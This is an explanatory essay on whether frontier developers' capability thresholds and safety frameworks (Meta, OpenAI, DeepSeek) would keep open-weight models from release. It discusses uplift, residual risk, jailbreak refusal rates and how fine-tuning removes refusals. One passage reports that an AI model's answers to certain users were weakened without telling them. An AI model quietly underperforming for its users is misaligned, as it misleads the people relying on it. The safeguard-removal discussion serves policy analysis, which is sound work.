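# Would Frontier Developers' Capability Thresholds Rule Out Open-Weight Models?

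## Open-weight models and capability thresholds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's products or programming interface (API). Several companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from those models. Most of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or halt. Advocates of open release argue that these thresholds will in practice keep the best models closed. Whether they are right depends on what a developer loses by publishing a model's weights and what a threshold requires it to keep.

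### What publishing the weights changes

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces. The model turns one piece of text into another through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a column from June 2026, reports that a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, stored in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

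An open-weight release makes less public than an open-source one. An open-source release, such as the OLMo models from the research institute AI2, includes the training data and training code along with the weights. Most well-known "open" models, including Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, come without the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild them from scratch or audit what went into them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights matter most for risk because access to them lets someone repurpose a model, whether or not the rest is public.

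Open-weight models have considerable practical advantages. A hospital or a bank can run the model inside its own network and keep confidential records off other companies' machines. It can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on its own examples, which with current methods can take a few hours on a single high-end graphics processor. It no longer depends on the provider's prices or timetable. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. Researchers can also study a published model directly, without the developer's permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, gave similar reasons in a risk policy of December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language account of that policy, adds the less common argument that defenders can adapt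 open models to their own needs, which makes them less dependent on any single closed system.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the control it would have over a hosted model, where it can watch how people use the service, block requests, close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that once the files have spread, the developer has much less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using copies of the old one. Licence terms can still forbid certain uses, but Özcan and her co-authors point to allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. DeepSeek's plans for after release are modest. According to 程, it will follow public reports and research on its released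 models and take complaints through a contact channel.

Some protections are part of the released model itself, chiefly its training to refuse dangerous requests, but they are fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says bad actors can disable them by retraining the model on harmful examples. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened them while fine-tuning for other purposes.

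This matters because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that, in June 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about four months on a combined index of capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a lag of only several months. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could therefore appear in a downloadable one within a year, unless someone decides to prevent it.

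### How a threshold works

A framework is meant to settle that decision before the developer is under pressure to launch. The procedure has four steps. Biological weapons are a convenient example because most of the frameworks cover that risk.

The developer first names a catastrophic outcome and a plausible path to it, such as a person with ordinary scientific training using the model to produce and release a known pathogen. It then tests the model for the abilities this path requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the frontier model evaluator METR, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions. Such tests have to bring out everything the model can do, because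 if poor prompting hides a dangerous ability, someone will eventually find a prompt that reveals it.

Next the developer assigns a level, which determines the safeguards. Microsoft, for instance, uses low, medium, high and critical. Safeguards, which some companies call mitigations, are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as refusal training, filters on questions and answers, monitoring of use and account bans. Frameworks usually also call for weight security, meaning protection of the parameters against theft or leakage. If the safeguards fall short, the developer is supposed to hold the release back.

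Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, judged for a particular form of release. In a hypothetical example, 100 science graduates attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure. With textbooks and a search engine, 5 succeed. With the model and no safeguards, 20 succeed, so the uplift is 15 successes per hundred. The developer then offers the model on its own website, where a filter stops most of the relevant questions and staff close the accounts of people who keep asking. Successes fall to 6, one more than without the model. The residual risk of the hosted service depends on that extra success per hundred, the number of people who would try, and the harm each could do. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the filter and account bans no longer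 apply to people who run the model themselves. If they also train away its refusals, successes return to 20.

The same model can therefore have an acceptable residual risk as an online service and an unacceptable one when its files are published. DeepSeek accounts for this by testing candidates for open release with its online service's protections switched off. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model through the website or API does not automatically permit publication of its files.

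The uplift in this example also depends heavily on the baseline. If 18 of the graduates would succeed with a different model they could already download, the uplift from the new one is 2. Developers use different baselines. OpenAI defines its "High" level for biological and chemical risk relative to the tools available in 2021, so models released later do not raise the baseline. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest ones already available.

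### Who has a framework

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve policies, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers in terms of what their models can do.

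Companies revise these policies often. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the version history in METR's *Published company policies* has since reached 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies by a campaigning nonprofit, noted updates from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but its reviewers also found that the first four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. An academic assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the twelve policies a median score of about 18%. It found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A vague threshold may fail to prevent any open release, or it may give a company grounds to withhold whatever model it likes.

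Few of the leading open-weight developers have frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found none from Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai or DeepSeek, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) had all signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three among the signatories that had yet to publish one.

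The entry for DeepSeek is now out of date. On 3 December 2026 the company released a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers, based on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier. An ethics committee of at least seven members must approve releasing the weights of any model in the upper two tiers. DeepSeek assigns tiers separately for each area of risk, so a model that ranks in the middle overall can be in the top tier for cyberattacks, for example.

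| Developer | Published safety framework | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Closed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Flagships closed; gpt-oss open-weight |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Gemini closed; Gemma open-weight |
| Meta | Yes | Llama open-weight; Muse Spark (April 2026) closed |
| DeepSeek | Yes, since December 2026 | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | None as of June 2026 | Qwen largely open-weight; latest flagship announced without weights |
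| Z.ai | None as of June 2026 | GLM open-weight |
| Mistral | No full framework as of June 2026 | Open-weight |
| Moonshot AI | Not among the twelve of December 2025 | Kimi open-weight |

The split between companies with and without frameworks only roughly matches the split between closed and open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published weights while having a framework in force. Companies without a framework can still take precautions. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* describes general safety principles at Alibaba and Tencent, and a Chinese system that relies more on state rules than on company promises. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent models, and that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations of weaknesses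 in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. These measures are real, but outsiders cannot tell in advance at what point they would stop a release.

### Ban, foreclosure and delay

The thresholds that METR quotes describe abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and do not forbid open weights as a category. They could therefore rule out open release only through the last of the four steps, the safeguards. Eleven of the twelve policies METR compared include measures to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights, which a developer cannot do while offering them for download. Many of the safeguards on use run only on the developer's own servers, so they would not protect downloaded copies. The question is whether a model that crosses a threshold could still meet the requirements in some other way once its weights are public.

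Arguments about whether capability thresholds would rule out open-weight models tend to conflate three outcomes. A ban prohibits publishing weights regardless of test results. Foreclosure means that no open-weight release at or near the frontier could satisfy the rules, even though no rule explicitly bans open weights. A delay means that developers release the weights later than they otherwise would.

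DeepSeek's top tier shows why a ban needs to be distinguished from foreclosure. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company may still release the weights of a model that matches the frontier in some area of risk, provided it can document a sufficient margin between the residual risk and its red lines. The policy is therefore not a ban. Whether it amounts to foreclosure depends on whether frontier models can meet that condition with the service's protections switched off, which the policy's text cannot settle. If none ever can, the effect on anyone hoping to download one is the same as under a ban.

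Governments can produce the same effect. A Chinese draft proposal from October 2026 would ban the export of certain AI tools for cyberattack and could limit the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. As Ding and Anderson describe it, the proposal depends on capability, not on the form of release. But a developer cannot confine a freely downloadable file to one country, so a strict version might leave no lawful way to publish the strongest models.

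A developer's decision to withhold a model's weights is weak evidence by itself that a capability threshold ruled out their release. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, but as of June it had published no threshold that could have required this. Companies keep models closed for commercial reasons, or because they expect new regulation. To attribute the decision to a threshold, one has to show that the developer would otherwise have released the weights.

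Delays can be short. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Delays can also be built into a developer's rules. Under DeepSeek's comparisons, a model that is too strong to publish freely today may drop to the lowest tier once other companies have released something stronger. If every developer waited until the frontier had moved on, each model would eventually be released, but no open-weight model would ever be at the frontier, and the delays would together amount to foreclosure. The length of the wait therefore matters, and the four-month lag of June 2026 is a useful yardstick because most of the leading open-weight developers had no published framework when Epoch measured it.

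## The claim that thresholds shut out open models

Before any company had a safety framework, advocates of open models were already warning that safety rules would close off the frontier. Most of their writing since then is about governments, and only some of it concerns the thresholds that developers set for themselves, so it matters whom each writer is arguing with.

### What the advocates oppose

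Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave the fullest early version of this claim in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). The essay responded to the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act and to a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Howard wrote it in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework, so he cannot have been responding to voluntary thresholds.

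Howard argues that a large model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and let people use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The few people who hold the full model then have far more power than everyone else, and others will try to steal the weights or take over the organisations that own them. He thinks this concentration of power is the greater danger if AI becomes enormously powerful, and that ordinary liability for misuse is enough if it does not. He would regulate risky uses and protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, but would not regulate model development.

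He agrees with the regulators on one point, writing that an open model trained exactly like an approved closed one "can still never provide the same safety guarantees", because anyone can retrain it for another purpose.

Other early critics were also concerned with laws. IEEE Spectrum described how the first EU and US rules imposed extra requirements on models above a legal threshold. That threshold, unlike the companies' capability thresholds, depended partly on the computing power used in training.

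The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, is also about government. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and 21 other organisations signed first, and by 3 August Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits from the US government.

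That reading fits the text. The signatories say that prohibition is the wrong response to the risks of open weights, and they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They do not discuss developers' own thresholds. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published frameworks with thresholds before they signed. The two positions are consistent, since a company can oppose a legal ban and still decline to publish its own strongest model.

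*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) comes closest to making a case against the developers themselves. In this article for the magazine AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, complains that OpenAI and Meta were both starting to open only models behind the frontier and keep their frontier models closed, and that both cited uncertain risks as a reason. He thinks uncertainty should count in favor of openness, so risk estimates held with little confidence should carry less weight. In his view, powerful open models should be legal by default, and a government should restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would deal with it.

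Brooks would accept a rule that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document why they went ahead. Those steps are a good part of what a safety framework does. But he rejects closing a model when the results leave the danger unclear. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. By April 2026 Nathan Lambert, another advocate of open models, was describing the danger to computer systems as far more tangible than the fears that had surrounded GPT-4, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

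In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg makes a broader objection. He opposes limits on the capabilities that individuals can use, and any policy that slows American releases "even by a month". He thinks the worst case is a leading lab training a powerful model and keeping it for itself. But he does not reject conditions on release. He says that labs should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and that he would change his approach if harmful cases began to appear. He also says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. He promises to resume releasing "some" open models, but does not say what the criteria would require of a model whose weights Meta planned to publish.

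Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, questions whether the control that open developers give up was worth much. In testimony to Congress in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that nobody can monitor or revoke an open model. Krikorian (2026) answers in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, so it covers only the company's customers, who don't include the people Amodei fears.

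Krikorian's point holds where a comparable model is already available to download, which was true of most abilities in 2026 but not of the newest. Someone planning an attack would presumably want the best model they could get. If that model were available only as a hosted service, they would have to become a customer, and the developer could then watch them and cut them off.

### The argument in five premises

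These texts contain the parts of an argument that none of them sets out whole. It has five premises:

1. Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its capabilities, whatever the form of release.
2. A developer may release a model over a threshold only with safeguards that reduce the risk enough.
3. No sufficient safeguard survives publication of the weights.
4. Every model near the frontier will soon be over a threshold.
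5. The thresholds bind the developers who would otherwise publish.

The premises together lead to the conclusion, foreclosure. If a company is about to publish a model near the frontier, the model is over a threshold (premise 4), and releasing it in a different form does not change that (premise 1). The company therefore needs safeguards (premise 2), but no adequate safeguard works on a downloaded copy (premise 3). If it must obey the rule (premise 5), it cannot publish the model. If the same is true of every company in its position, nobody can download a frontier model.

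The claim depends on each of its premises. Without the first, developers could set separate thresholds for open release. A more lenient threshold would allow the release of some capable open models. A much stricter one would be close to a ban, and the dispute would then be about an explicit rule against open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from November 2026, notes that nobody had yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and argues that these models need a different margin of safety. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy partly addresses this by setting special conditions for publishing weights.

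The second premise matters because a threshold could trigger a milder response, such as a report to a regulator or a board review. It could also let the developer weigh the risk against the benefits of release, as Brooks wants. In either case, a company could cross the threshold and still publish the weights.

Howard's remark about safety guarantees nearly states the third premise, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) relies on a similar point to argue against publishing the strongest models. But the premise is that no *sufficient* safeguard survives, and whether that is true depends partly on which safeguards a framework counts. Brooks points out that many of the barriers to a catastrophe are maintained by people other than the developer. Synthetic biology companies can control access to dangerous materials, software makers can repair vulnerabilities, and banks can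 block payments. These barriers work the same way whether the attacker's model is open or closed. The November proposal accounts for them by including society's resilience among the four factors it uses to estimate harm. Far fewer open models will be acceptable under a framework that counts only the developer's safeguards than under one that includes these other barriers.

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) shows how much depends on the fourth premise. It considers Anthropic's statement that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, after which the statement would cover no open model near the frontier.

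The prediction could be wrong. Lambert recalls that people thought open models were extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares passed. Even so, he allows that hacking might make it "morally grey" to release models above some level of capability. The premise also depends on a fixed threshold, but the threshold keeps moving if a developer compares each model with those already available, as DeepSeek does.

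Without the fifth premise, the argument applies only to companies that already planned to keep their models closed. A voluntary framework binds only the company that wrote it. Anthropic, for example, never meant to release Claude's weights, so its thresholds don't change whether they are released. Thresholds affect other developers only if those developers adopt them or someone imposes them. Brooks describes one way this could happen without a licensing law. Several US states have considered making developers liable when third parties misuse their models. A developer who wants to know what counts as reasonable care will find little guidance except "contested frameworks, opaque risk thresholds" and customs that mostly come from closed developers. A court might then judge an open developer by a standard that only a closed one could meet.

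Krikorian says that American restrictions would not work because most of the labs publishing frontier-class weights are beyond the US government's reach. If so, the restrictions could not stop those labs from publishing, which is also a reason to doubt that they would shut out open models. Anyone who says both that restrictions are futile and that they will shut out open models has to mean something narrower, for example that the rules would end American open models at the frontier while Chinese ones continued. The July letter's warning about driving innovation overseas fits that narrower claim.

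Some people accept all five premises and are content with the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* recommends closed weights for its top tier of models and open weights for the two tiers below. Özcan and colleagues want the openness of a release to depend on demonstrated safety, so a model that nobody can show to be safe would stay closed. On this view, thresholds that ruled out open models at the frontier would be working as intended. To object to that outcome, advocates of open models have to show that open weights are valuable at the frontier itself.

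### The case for openness at the frontier

Many of the usual benefits, such as privacy and fine-tuning, are available from a model that is a year old. The July letter's own economic advice is to match each job to a suitable model and save frontier-scale ones for "genuine frontier problems". Brooks counts over 160,000 derivatives of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama, but most of this experimentation took place behind the frontier. He answers that if the best models become as basic to the economy as their makers predict, second-best ones will not be enough. Three further arguments apply more directly to the strongest models.

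The signatories of the July letter argue that many outside researchers will find weaknesses in a published model and build better safeguards for it, as programmers do for open-source software, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Brooks gives examples of what a buyer might look for, such as hidden backdoors in the code a model writes.

The comparison with open-source software does not hold for repairs. When someone finds a hole in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix that users have every reason to install, but an attacker with an unsafe version of an open-weight model would want to keep it. Anthropic disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. Outside testing before release would also provide some of the scrutiny without requiring the developer to publish anything, though only testers approved by the developer or the government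 could take part.

Advocates also argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, people would use theirs to find and fix vulnerabilities, and systems would end up more secure than they are today. He notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, relied on widely available open models to handle a recent security incident.

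The argument is persuasive where repairs are fast. Biology is the hard case because, as Anthropic says in its answer to the letter, an attacker might need only a capable model and common materials, while a vaccine takes years. Zuckerberg is also more guarded about biology, and puts much of his hope in controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments.

The cost of running a powerful model could limit both attackers and defenders. Lambert guesses that a model on the scale of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, might need about 100 high-end Nvidia chips and $10,000 a day to run, but he warns readers not to treat the figures as established. If they are roughly right, most teenagers could not afford to run such a model even if its weights were published, and neither could a rural hospital's IT department unless someone else paid. Lambert's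 stronger point is that while one private company chooses which defenders get access, everyone else depends on its judgement about the security of essential infrastructure.

Part of the disagreement is about whether there will be a warning before misuse causes major harm. Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open weights, expects misuse to begin with small incidents, such as a costly hack or a poisoning with a few victims, and thinks governments would then react quickly and probably too harshly. If so, restricting open models in advance gains little. But he admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the first attempt might come after models have become extremely dangerous.

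The last argument, about power, was tested in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, requiring a licence for use by any foreign national. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because, according to The Next Web, it could not practically check nationality across a shared cloud service. Ng (2026) concluded in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that businesses and other countries need AI that nobody else can terminate. A downloaded model meets that need. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said other models already offered the capability in question, an argument defenders of open weights often make.

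Open weights do less to spread the power to build models. Brooks concedes that frontier training may remain affordable only for a few rich firms, which may stop sharing their models when it no longer suits them. Alexander observes that having a model's weights lets people use it but doesn't enable them to become a frontier lab. Krikorian thinks much of the power is moving from the model to the software around it, which determines what an AI application can remember, reach and do, so a user could run an open model and still be locked into someone else's product. Open weights therefore protect people from losing a model they already have, but those people still depend on whoever trains the next one.

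### Effects and motives

The argument that thresholds shut out open models is about effects, but people often combine it with a claim about motives, that closed developers talk about safety to hold back competitors. Ng says this of Anthropic, which restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for research on competing language models and at first weakened the model's answers to such users without telling them. His complaint is serious, but it concerns the terms on which Anthropic serves its own customers. The company's reasons for those terms don't determine whether a threshold for biological weapons leaves room for an open release.

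Whether a policy would shut out open-weight models is a separate question from whether its supporters want it to. Alexander knows of safety advocates whose proposals would be incompatible with open-weight models and who regard this as collateral damage. A company could also want to shut out open competitors and fail, because its thresholds apply only to itself. Howard's fear that established firms would capture a licensing board and Anthropic's denial that it has ever sought a ban both concern motives, and the evidence for those is what companies lobby for.

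Krikorian separates the two better than most. He cites figures from his employer, Mozilla, that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about four per cent of the money, and he notes that the loudest safety arguments arrived just as models became cheap. He attributes this to incentives and says it is "not evidence of a conspiracy". Mozilla has incentives too, as do NVIDIA and Meta, whose businesses gain from cheap and plentiful models. If commercial interest were enough to discredit a view about open weights, it would discredit most participants on both sides.

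## What the frameworks require once a threshold is reached

The first two premises are that, under the frameworks, a model's capabilities determine whether it crosses a threshold, regardless of how it is released, and that a model over a threshold needs adequate safeguards. Meta's texts are the best place to start because Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models when it wrote its first framework, so it had good reason to allow open release.

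### Meta's three levels

Meta (2025) released version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. The framework starts from the outcomes Meta wants to prevent, such as the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios, which are ways someone could bring the outcome about. Meta then gives a model one of three ratings based on how much it would help a person carry out a scenario. Version 2 of the policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026 and kept the three levels but changed what they mean.

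| Level | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta may release it. | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Meta may deploy it. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario. "Do not release." Meta adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may deploy only with safeguards that it has shown to bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
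| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta stops development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta may continue only if risks are at acceptable levels. |

In the 2025 version of Meta's framework, a high rating meant "Do not release" until Meta had added enough safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. It could then release the model. Even a critical rating could change. Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again.

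None of the three levels treated open weights as a special case. Meta used "release" for everything from putting a model into its own products to giving it to outside researchers and developers, but it favored openness. It called transparency a key benefit of sharing weights, argued that publication lets the wider community assess a model independently, and said it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the framework's processes. It also promised to weigh benefits against risks for any model below the critical level, but the high level had no exception for benefits, including those of openness.

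### The changes of April 2026

The main test in Meta's 2025 text was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model. Read literally, this would have kept a model out of the critical level if another of similar ability was available elsewhere. The test in the 2026 text is mostly whether a model could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Several models can each be a material factor in the same attack, so a model can now meet the test even if a similar one is available elsewhere.

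Meta softened the consequences at the same time. According to its change log, the measure for critical models went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". For high models, the new wording mostly spells out a route that already existed. The change matters more at the critical level, because the test is now easier to meet and the response is less drastic. Permission to proceed under safeguards is more useful to a developer that keeps its model on its own servers than to one that wants to publish the weights, if few of the safeguards work on a downloaded copy.

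A smaller edit affects which harms count. Both versions of Meta's framework cover only outcomes that nobody can currently achieve with existing tools. Version 2 specifies that these are tools other than general-purpose AI, so a harm would stay on Meta's list even if a dangerous model already in circulation could enable it.

Meta also expresses less enthusiasm for open release. It removed its statement that it intended to keep releasing models openly, though it still counts shared weights among the benefits of an open approach, "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". Its 2025 research plans included better ways to monitor open-source models after release, while the 2026 plans refer to monitoring after deployment in general. None of these edits prohibits open release, which is now one of five kinds of deployment that Meta considers when it plans a model. The others are internal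 use, access for a few vetted outsiders, a trial with a small percentage of users, and a closed release in its own products.

### How the form of release affects the rating

Much of version 2 fits the first premise. Meta typically tests a version of the model without safety measures, and its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level from those results. They judge the residual risk separately, after engineers have added safeguards. If that were the whole procedure, the rating would depend on what the model can do, and the form of release would matter only later.

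Meta takes the planned deployment into account from the beginning. When it is considering publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model through an interface, it gives the model extra training in the dangerous subject to find the upper limit of its abilities. An outsider with the weights could do the same, but a user of an ordinary chat service could not.

For cyberattacks, Meta ties the threshold to performance "in a given deployment scenario". It first tests the model on simple hacking exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise, and Meta measures the share of exercises it solves at least once. If that share is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and will not go ahead with that deployment until it has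 run harder tests, such as an attack on a network of several machines with standard defences.

Suppose a model passes Meta's tests for use through an API, scoring 70% in every category. Meta is also considering publishing the weights, so it fine-tunes the model on hacking problems, and the score in one category rises to 80%. The same model now has a different rating for each type of release, so Meta may offer it through an API but may not publish the weights until it has been through the harder tests.

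The plan to publish a model's weights can also affect whether Meta rates it critical. A model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario counts as critical if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. If filters could contain that risk on Meta's servers but nothing could contain it on a downloaded copy, the model would be critical as an open release but not as a closed one. Meta would presumably drop the plan to publish before it restricted its own development work.

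OpenAI's approach is similar. The thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe abilities and do not mention how people get access. For example, a model is "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat. But OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model with the access they would actually have, including fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". It also counts releasing an existing model's weights as a significant change that may call for new reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards.

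The first premise is partly correct. Neither company has a more lenient threshold for open models, but the form of release does affect the rating. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the model faces harder tests, and these can put it over a threshold that it would have stayed under as a hosted service. This strengthens the overall argument that the thresholds rule out open-weight models, although advocates of open models can hardly call the harder tests arbitrary, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them.

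Some parts of Meta's assessment could favour an open model. Meta may consider how much an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get enough computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. A model that can provide extensive information about dangerous biology might therefore still not contribute substantially to a weapon, even with its weights public. For loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, Meta thinks the risk is about equally likely with any type of deployment, including purely internal use. Publishing the weights should therefore affect that rating less than the ratings for weapons or hacking.

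### Safeguards on use

Version 2 of Meta's framework supports the second premise almost word for word. Meta may deploy a model rated high risk only with safeguards that reduce its risk to moderate. Before launch, staff assess the remaining risk, and then the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. The framework still has a section on weighing benefits, but its rule for high-risk models has no exception for especially useful ones.

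How good the safeguards must be depends on who might attack them. For a closed deployment, Meta considers capable users who work through an API and write prompts to get around the model's refusals (jailbreaks). For open weights, it adds attackers who can change the model's behaviour by training it further. Refusals that withstand every known jailbreak are therefore not enough for an open release if an attacker can train them away.

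As an illustration for chemical and biological risks, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions that includes information useful for making biological weapons. Under a typical collection of jailbreaks, the minimum falls to 40%, so a model could answer more than half of the attacked questions unsafely and still meet the figure. Meta says it may ask for more where the model or the deployment increases the risk, and it also wants strong additional evidence that the safeguards hold up. But it sets no figure for refusals after retraining, the figure that matters most for published weights, so the people who approve a release would have to decide how much is enough.

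OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. By severe harm it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Against malicious users, it accepts three kinds of argument that a deployment is safe:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, for instance because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
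- **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI will catch or stop misuse before it does too much harm.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm.

Under OpenAI's framework, any one of robustness, monitoring or trust-based access can be enough if it covers every plausible route to the harm. Monitoring and trust-based access can't cover weights that anyone may download, so OpenAI would have to rely on robustness for a public release. Some of the robustness measures it lists, such as steering the model's internal workings as it answers, depend on whoever runs the model. Others, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, shape the weights themselves and could remain in place after release.

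OpenAI's framework lists "releasing weights" as one of the conditions of access that the company could vary between users, along with rate limits and permission to fine-tune. Nothing in the framework forbids a public release, and OpenAI applied it to its own open-weight gpt-oss models.

OpenAI itself judges what counts as "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and the board can reverse it. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in some circumstances when another developer releases a comparable model without them.

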